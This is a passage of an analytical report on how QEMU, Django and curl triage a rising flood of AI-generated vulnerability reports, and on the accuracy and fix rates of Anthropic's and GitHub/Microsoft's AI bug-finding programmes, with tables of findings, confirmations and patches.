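The July rule doesn't settle Bennée's example, even though the receiver only aborts, because somebody still has to check whether a guest could cause the same bad value without touching the stream. The report concerned the IOMMU, a device that the guest's operating system configures to control which memory other devices can use. If a hostile guest could configure it to make every genuine migration fail, the operator might be unable to move that guest before shutting down the host for repairs. Rosas's draft listed a permanent block on migration as a security problem. The published rule leaves that list out because Berrangé preferred to document only what is definitely excluded and judge the rest case by case.

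The expert also has to check that an abort is the worst outcome. *Stack buffer overflow in QEMU e1000e after malformed migration state* (Qian, 2026) reports a bug, found by an AI-assisted code audit, in which an altered stream had a more serious result than an abort. The proof of concept set the length of a network card's data record to 64 bytes, although QEMU had reserved a buffer of only 32. When a network packet arrived after the migration, QEMU wrote past the end of the buffer, and ASan confirmed the overflow. An attacker might be able to use such an overflow to run code on the destination host.

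Qian rated this flaw 9.8 out of 10, "assuming the destination accepts an attacker-controlled migration stream". The rating depends mostly on that condition, which an attacker who has already taken over QEMU on the source host could meet. Such an attacker might then use the flaw to reach a second host. Rosas's draft assumed that this attacker should gain no further privileges, but a bug of this kind could make that assumption false. Someone who knows how operators separate their hosts has to judge how much the attacker would gain.

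Qian had good reason to regard the stream as hostile. QEMU's security page still lists live migration among the untrusted network protocols, a few paragraphs above the July rule. QEMU's *Migration* guide also tells the project's developers to treat an incoming stream as hostile and make sure it can't overrun buffers. That can be good engineering advice even if the bugs it prevents aren't vulnerabilities. But an agent that read only the list of untrusted protocols, and not the July rule, would wrongly conclude that these bugs count as vulnerabilities.

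At least one altered-stream flaw did become an official vulnerability. *vhost inflight migration buffer size truncation causes heap buffer overflow* (김, March 2026) describes a buffer size that QEMU stores in 64 bits but reads back as a signed 32-bit value. If the stream gives a size of 2,147,483,648 bytes, the destination allocates a buffer of that size but then reads the number as −2,147,483,648. Converted to an unsigned 64-bit length, this becomes about 18 billion billion bytes, so QEMU can keep copying past the end of the buffer.

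An AI tool had flagged the mismatch, and the reporter traced it through the code by hand but had no working proof of concept. The report did answer the questions that QEMU's reviewers ask, including who the attacker would be (somebody who controls the source host or can write to the migration connection). Cascella (2026) of Red Hat, the software company that coordinates CVE entries for QEMU, lists the same two requirements in *CVE-2026-6426 qemu* and gives the severity as low. Qian's score of 9.8 depends on much the same kind of attacker.

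The dates may explain why this flaw got a CVE entry when the July rule seems to exclude it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-6426* (2026) reports that Red Hat reserved the number in April, before the rule appeared, and published the entry in August. The entry may reflect the older practice, or the maintainers may still treat memory corruption more seriously than an abort.

### A flood of plausible reports

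Bennée dates the rise in QEMU's bug reports to about March 2026 and links it to language models getting better at finding security flaws. One person filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes. Even at 15 minutes each, these would take a maintainer 30 hours. Bennée adds that bad reports have become harder to recognise, so the project has had to debate how much effort to spend on them to avoid missing a real flaw.

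QEMU's security reports used to go to an email address that depended on one volunteer. In June 2026, the project replaced this with confidential issues in its ordinary bug tracker, which lets more maintainers share the work. QEMU's *Security Process* tells maintainers to make an issue public if it falls outside the security boundary or has no meaningful potential for misuse. AI agents run by the project may help sort reports. The same month, *[PATCH] gitlab* (Berrangé, 2026) added a note to the bug form requiring reporters to disclose any use of automated tools and fully validate their findings.

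More reviewers don't help if none of them knows the code. About two-thirds of QEMU's code has maintainers with time to look after it, but nearly half of the open confidential issues concern undermaintained parts. Bennée writes that these issues have been triaged but that nobody is likely to look at them. The reporter can't easily tell this from a rejection. The delay may do little harm where the code simulates an obscure old computer, but somebody has to establish that before setting the issue aside.

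Bennée also asks reporters to have their agents rewrite elaborate harnesses in QEMU's own test framework. A maintainer can then run the test with familiar tools, without first studying several hundred lines of unfamiliar code, and keep it after the repair. The test makes the crash easier to reproduce but doesn't show that it is reachable. A proposed patch also helps, because a maintainer can often understand the problem faster from a few changed lines than from pages of analysis.

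### What a rejection costs

Django's prepared replies take seconds to send, give every reporter the same answer, and include a reason that reporters can act on. For example, somebody who receives the slugify reply knows to look for a route through a documented form. But a tired reviewer may recognise the function's name and send the reply without noticing that the report already contains such a route.

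Django reduces this risk by asking for short reports with a brief description, a minimal proof of concept and the versions tested, without severity scores or long background sections. It also asks people to wait for an answer before sending another report. A reviewer can see in a few lines whether the proof of concept uses a form or calls a helper directly, whereas the one sentence about who controls the input is easy to miss in a 4,000-word report.

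Studying each report individually is more likely to catch an unusual but real flaw, such as a guest that can block its own migration. But it takes time from the few people who could also be repairing confirmed flaws, and some parts of QEMU's code have no such person. The easiest improvement would be to require reporters to state who the attacker is, what that person already controls and what they would gain. The report behind CVE-2026-6426 gave most of this information without a working demonstration, and that gave reviewers more to judge than another crash would have.

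It is hard to say how often either project wrongly rejects a report. CVE-2026-6426 shows no sign of an earlier dismissal, and there is no known case of either team dismissing a report as out of scope and later accepting it. This is only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare. Django handles reports by private email, so a reversal might leave no public trace, and a reporter who receives a firm prepared reply may give up.

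## Anthropic and GitHub: filtering and counting findings at scale

Django's and QEMU's maintainers judge reports after they arrive, but an organisation that scans many projects can filter its findings before sending them. Anthropic does this for bugs its Claude models find in open-source software, and GitHub and its parent company Microsoft tried it on six projects in a 2026 pilot. Both have published figures on their success, though Anthropic's accuracy rate includes some bugs that attackers normally can't reach.

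### From candidate to fix

On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts findings at each stage between discovery and repair:

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

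Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any "distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produces. The definition therefore covers both a crash from a harness that calls a function with arguments the program could never pass to it and a suspicion that Claude never tested.

Six outside firms review the candidates that Anthropic passes to them. They reproduce each one, decide whether the bug is real, rate its severity and write the report for the maintainers. This work is slow, and the number of unreviewed candidates grew from 21,119 in May to 31,590 in November. The October update listed 29,439 candidates and 6,123 reviews. Over the following month, Claude added 8,527 candidates while the firms reviewed 253.

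The 94.2% figure therefore covers only a sixth of the candidates. It may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic prioritizes critical- and high-severity findings instead of choosing at random.

It doesn't describe most of the reports that maintainers received, either. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports went out after a firm's review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 (63%) directly, without independent review, and warns that they may include false positives. Some of these went to maintainers who had asked for unreviewed findings. The firms had also judged over 4,000 more bugs real than had reached maintainers after review. Some of these duplicate known bugs, and others are waiting until somebody has time to report them.

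Anthropic also counts 3,635 reports as "acknowledged", which only means that the maintainer replied, so the count includes any report whose maintainer answered that the crash is impossible in practice.

Even the number of reports is not fully reliable. It fell between October and November because Anthropic found that many reported findings duplicated its own earlier ones and stopped counting them, along with some it had withdrawn.

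### What counts as a true positive

Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the reviewing firm confirms that the bug is real. This explicitly includes previously reported bugs and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, such as those outside the project's threat model or in code that "isn't typically reachable". A crash can therefore be a true positive by Anthropic's definition and still be a false confirmation in the sense used here.

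The effect on the accuracy rate is easy to calculate. Let f be the share of the 6,009 confirmed bugs that are out of scope or unreachable. If Anthropic counted them separately, the rate for the remaining bugs would be 94.2% × (1 − f):

| f | In scope and reachable | Real, but out of scope or unreachable | Not real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.2% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 84.8% | 9.4% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 70.7% | 23.6% | 5.8% |
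| 50% | 47.1% | 47.1% | 5.8% |

The dashboard doesn't give f, so nobody can tell which row is closest to the truth. The firms may also have rejected some unreachable crashes, which would already be counted among the 367 findings judged not real. The dashboard doesn't break down the reasons for those rejections.

Anthropic explains that it relies on the firms for this figure and learns from maintainers only later whether they plan to fix a bug. That was a good reason when the programme was new, but by November maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports, and those replies could supply the missing number. By sorting a random sample of 200, Anthropic could estimate the share of out-of-scope and unreachable bugs among the answered reports to within about seven percentage points.

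The firms' severity ratings give an indirect hint. Anthropic says the firms tend to rate bugs lower than Claude does because they consider project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have. The two ratings agree for 88% of the 1,868 findings compared on the dashboard, but of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, the firms lowered 132 (44%), including 14 that they rated low. A firm might lower a rating because the attacker needs unusual access or because the damage is small, and the comparison doesn't separate the two reasons.

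The descriptions in the dashboard's list of published advisories also vary in how much they convey about the attacker. One critical bug in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, has the title "Heap-buffer-overflow in sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc:827". That file belongs to the sanitizer, so the title doesn't name the faulty part of FreeRDP. Another FreeRDP entry, "Pre-auth server heap overflow decrypting client random", shows that a client can attack the server before logging in. The first bug is just as real, and its full report will contain more detail, but a maintainer choosing which of 50 reports to open first learns much more from the second title.

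When Anthropic commits to a finding, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the finding's details, including the steps to reproduce it and a fingerprint of the proof of concept. Once the disclosure period ends, anyone can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed those details. The hash stays listed even if Anthropic withdraws the finding. However, it can't show whether the proof of concept used a genuine entry point.

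### OSS Scanner: reports without human review

In October 2026 Anthropic began offering to skip the human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives the backlog of unreviewed candidates as the reason, and also argues that AI-written reports have improved. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, language models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

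The new service, OSS Scanner, scans a project periodically and sends the model's reports directly to its maintainers. This departs from Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, which aims for human-reviewed reports at a pace that suits maintainers, so projects must opt in. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as a fast track for established projects that already keep up with verified reports of high and critical severity. The entry criteria come from OSS-Fuzz and favour software exposed to remote attacks. Each report explains how to reproduce the flaw and, where possible, how to fix it.

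Without the human review, the model has to judge reachability itself, but maintainers can help it. They can specify what to test, which inputs to treat as potentially malicious and how to rate severity, according to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026). A maintainer of a library like FlatBuffers could specify in advance whether an unverified buffer counts as hostile input, which OSS-Fuzz-Gen's validation agent had to guess. This guidance supplies the threat model but doesn't ensure that the scanner follows it. Anthropic acknowledges that reports can overstate severity or rest on a misunderstanding of a project's security assumptions.

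Before the launch, penetration testers (people who attack systems to find their weaknesses) assessed 97 findings from an early version, all of them in 48 projects and rated high or critical. Anthropic said 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. That is a strong result for raw model output, but the testers made these judgments, and the projects' maintainers might have applied a different standard.

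Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, an early recipient of Anthropic's reports, told Pogorelec that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's, including raw output, were as good as people's and sometimes better. Arapov added that a report with a real exploit attached is nearly finished work because an engineer can verify it at once. PoC-Gym's simulated attacks show a limit to this, since a program can look like an exploit without attacking the library.

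Anthropic may usually publish a finding's details after 90 days. It doesn't apply this deadline to unreviewed findings unless it later validates them, because it would be unfair to make maintainers meet a deadline for each one. Projects can also pause the reports or leave the scheme.

### curl's verdict on 45 findings

curl joined at the end of October, and on 5 November it received an email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. The scanner rated one as medium and the others as low. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the maintainers had not yet analysed when Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, described the results two weeks later.

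The maintainers confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as "just bugs" and found that three weren't bugs. The last finding described the problem backwards, and the patch it proposed would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

These verdicts make it possible to score the same 45 findings in different ways:

| What counts as a success | Findings | Share |
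|---|---|---|
| The finding identified a real problem | 41 | 91% |
| The maintainers had dealt with the problem by 18 November | 30 | 67% |
| The maintainers confirmed a vulnerability | 5 | 11% |

The top row is closest to Anthropic's definition of a true positive, and its 91% is similar to the dashboard's 94.2%. If a firm had reviewed this batch using the dashboard's definition, the result could have looked excellent even though curl considered only one finding in nine a vulnerability. The gap was similar in the earlier Mythos scan of curl, where the team accepted one of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

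Curl's 11% can't be generalized to all of Anthropic's findings. The scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, whereas the firms concentrate on critical and high-severity findings. The curl project had also recently raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have passed a few months earlier. Stenberg doesn't break the 36 down by reason. Some may have involved API misuse or an attacker whom curl's policy excludes, while others were too unlikely to cause harm.

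Curl's other vulnerability reports are a fairer comparison. About 43% of those sent earlier in 2026 turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% in this batch. Stenberg concludes that the scanner's reports are of high quality but label bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. Stenberg also notes that AI tools tend to find problems that no user has ever run into. That is a good reason to put off fixing an ordinary bug, but it matters little for a security flaw, since attackers look for situations that ordinary users avoid.

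Even useful findings took a lot of work. Stenberg filed each one as a separate public issue over several days to soften the impact on the team. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to read an overlong report and write the fix. Stenberg writes that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. The scanner could probably avoid much of the irritation by listing most of the 44 low-severity findings separately as ordinary bugs, without losing any information.

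### Codename MDASH: from thousands of findings to 99 reports

GitHub and Microsoft did the opposite and added people to the process. Codename MDASH is an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, which Microsoft also uses on Windows, including the kernel and the Hyper-V virtualisation software. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot that turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects.

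The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) lists the steps:

1. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code.
2. GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicate findings.
3. Seven researchers from Microsoft's FORGE Lab checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a fix. This took about two days per project on average.
4. The team sent the maintainers private reports with the proposed fixes.

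The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty, all of which had received money from a GitHub fund for open-source security. By 15 November their maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities, and 14 of the fixes had appeared in official releases.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than about 5% of the raw findings became reports. The rest weren't necessarily false, because some were duplicates and the researchers may have left out real bugs that were too minor to report. 商傳媒 gives no count of findings the team discarded as unreachable or as API misuse, so the pilot can't be used to estimate how common false confirmations were.

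The time spent suggests that automated filtering removed most findings before the researchers checked the rest by hand. They spent two days on each of six projects, or 12 days in total. Even if all seven researchers had worked full time on each of those days, they would have had only about 20 minutes for each of 2,000 findings. An ImageMagick maintainer told the team that reading and understanding a single security report usually takes 30 minutes to an hour, and the researchers also had to develop fixes. It would be useful to know how the filtering treated crashes in internal functions, because no person would have seen a finding it wrongly discarded.

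The benefit to maintainers is clearer. At the ImageMagick maintainer's rate, reading 2,000 raw findings would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, while reading 99 reports would take 50 to 100. A maintainer of Netty, a networking framework for Java, said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck and that repairing them depended on the maintainers' limited time. Proposed fixes help directly with repairs. They could also help show whether a crash is reachable, because a researcher deciding where to put a missing check needs to know which callers already perform it.

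### Counting fixes instead of confirmed bugs

Anthropic itself describes the number of patches as a more reliable measure of impact than the number of true positives, though a slow one. A patch shows that somebody who knows the code thought the problem was worth the work. It is harder for the sender to influence, too, as the sources of the main figures show:

| Figure | Who made the judgement | Who published it |
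|---|---|---|
| 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed findings are real | Firms working with Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 85 of 97 early OSS Scanner findings met the criteria | Penetration testers | Anthropic |
| 629 of 5,087 reported findings fixed | Maintainers | Anthropic |
| 99 MDASH findings worth reporting | Microsoft researchers | GitHub and Microsoft |
| 55 of 99 MDASH reports fixed | Maintainers | GitHub and Microsoft |
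| 5 of 45 OSS Scanner findings are vulnerabilities | curl's maintainers | curl's lead developer |

Fixes are a poor measure of reachability. Of the scanner's 45 findings, curl's maintainers dealt with about 30 but considered only five to be vulnerabilities, so most of the repairs were for ordinary bugs. A reachable bug may also remain unpatched because no maintainer has had time to fix it, as in the neglected parts of QEMU. Advisories are a better measure, since maintainers decide whether to issue them. By November, Anthropic's findings had received 230 CVE entries and 503 GitHub advisories, but a single finding can have both, so the total of 733 overstates the number of vulnerabilities.

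The fix rates of the two programmes are also hard to compare, because the programmes may count fixes differently and they reported to different kinds of projects. Maintainers had fixed 12% of Anthropic's reported findings and 56% of those from MDASH, the smaller programme, whose hand-checked reports and proposed fixes may have helped. The dashboard describes a patched bug as one for which maintainers have created and released a fix, but its glossary requires only that a patch has landed. If Anthropic counts only released fixes, the matching figure for MDASH is 14 of 99, or 14%, and most of the difference disappears. MDASH's reports also went to six funded projects taking part in a pilot, while Anthropic's went to 680 projects, many of which hadn't asked for them.
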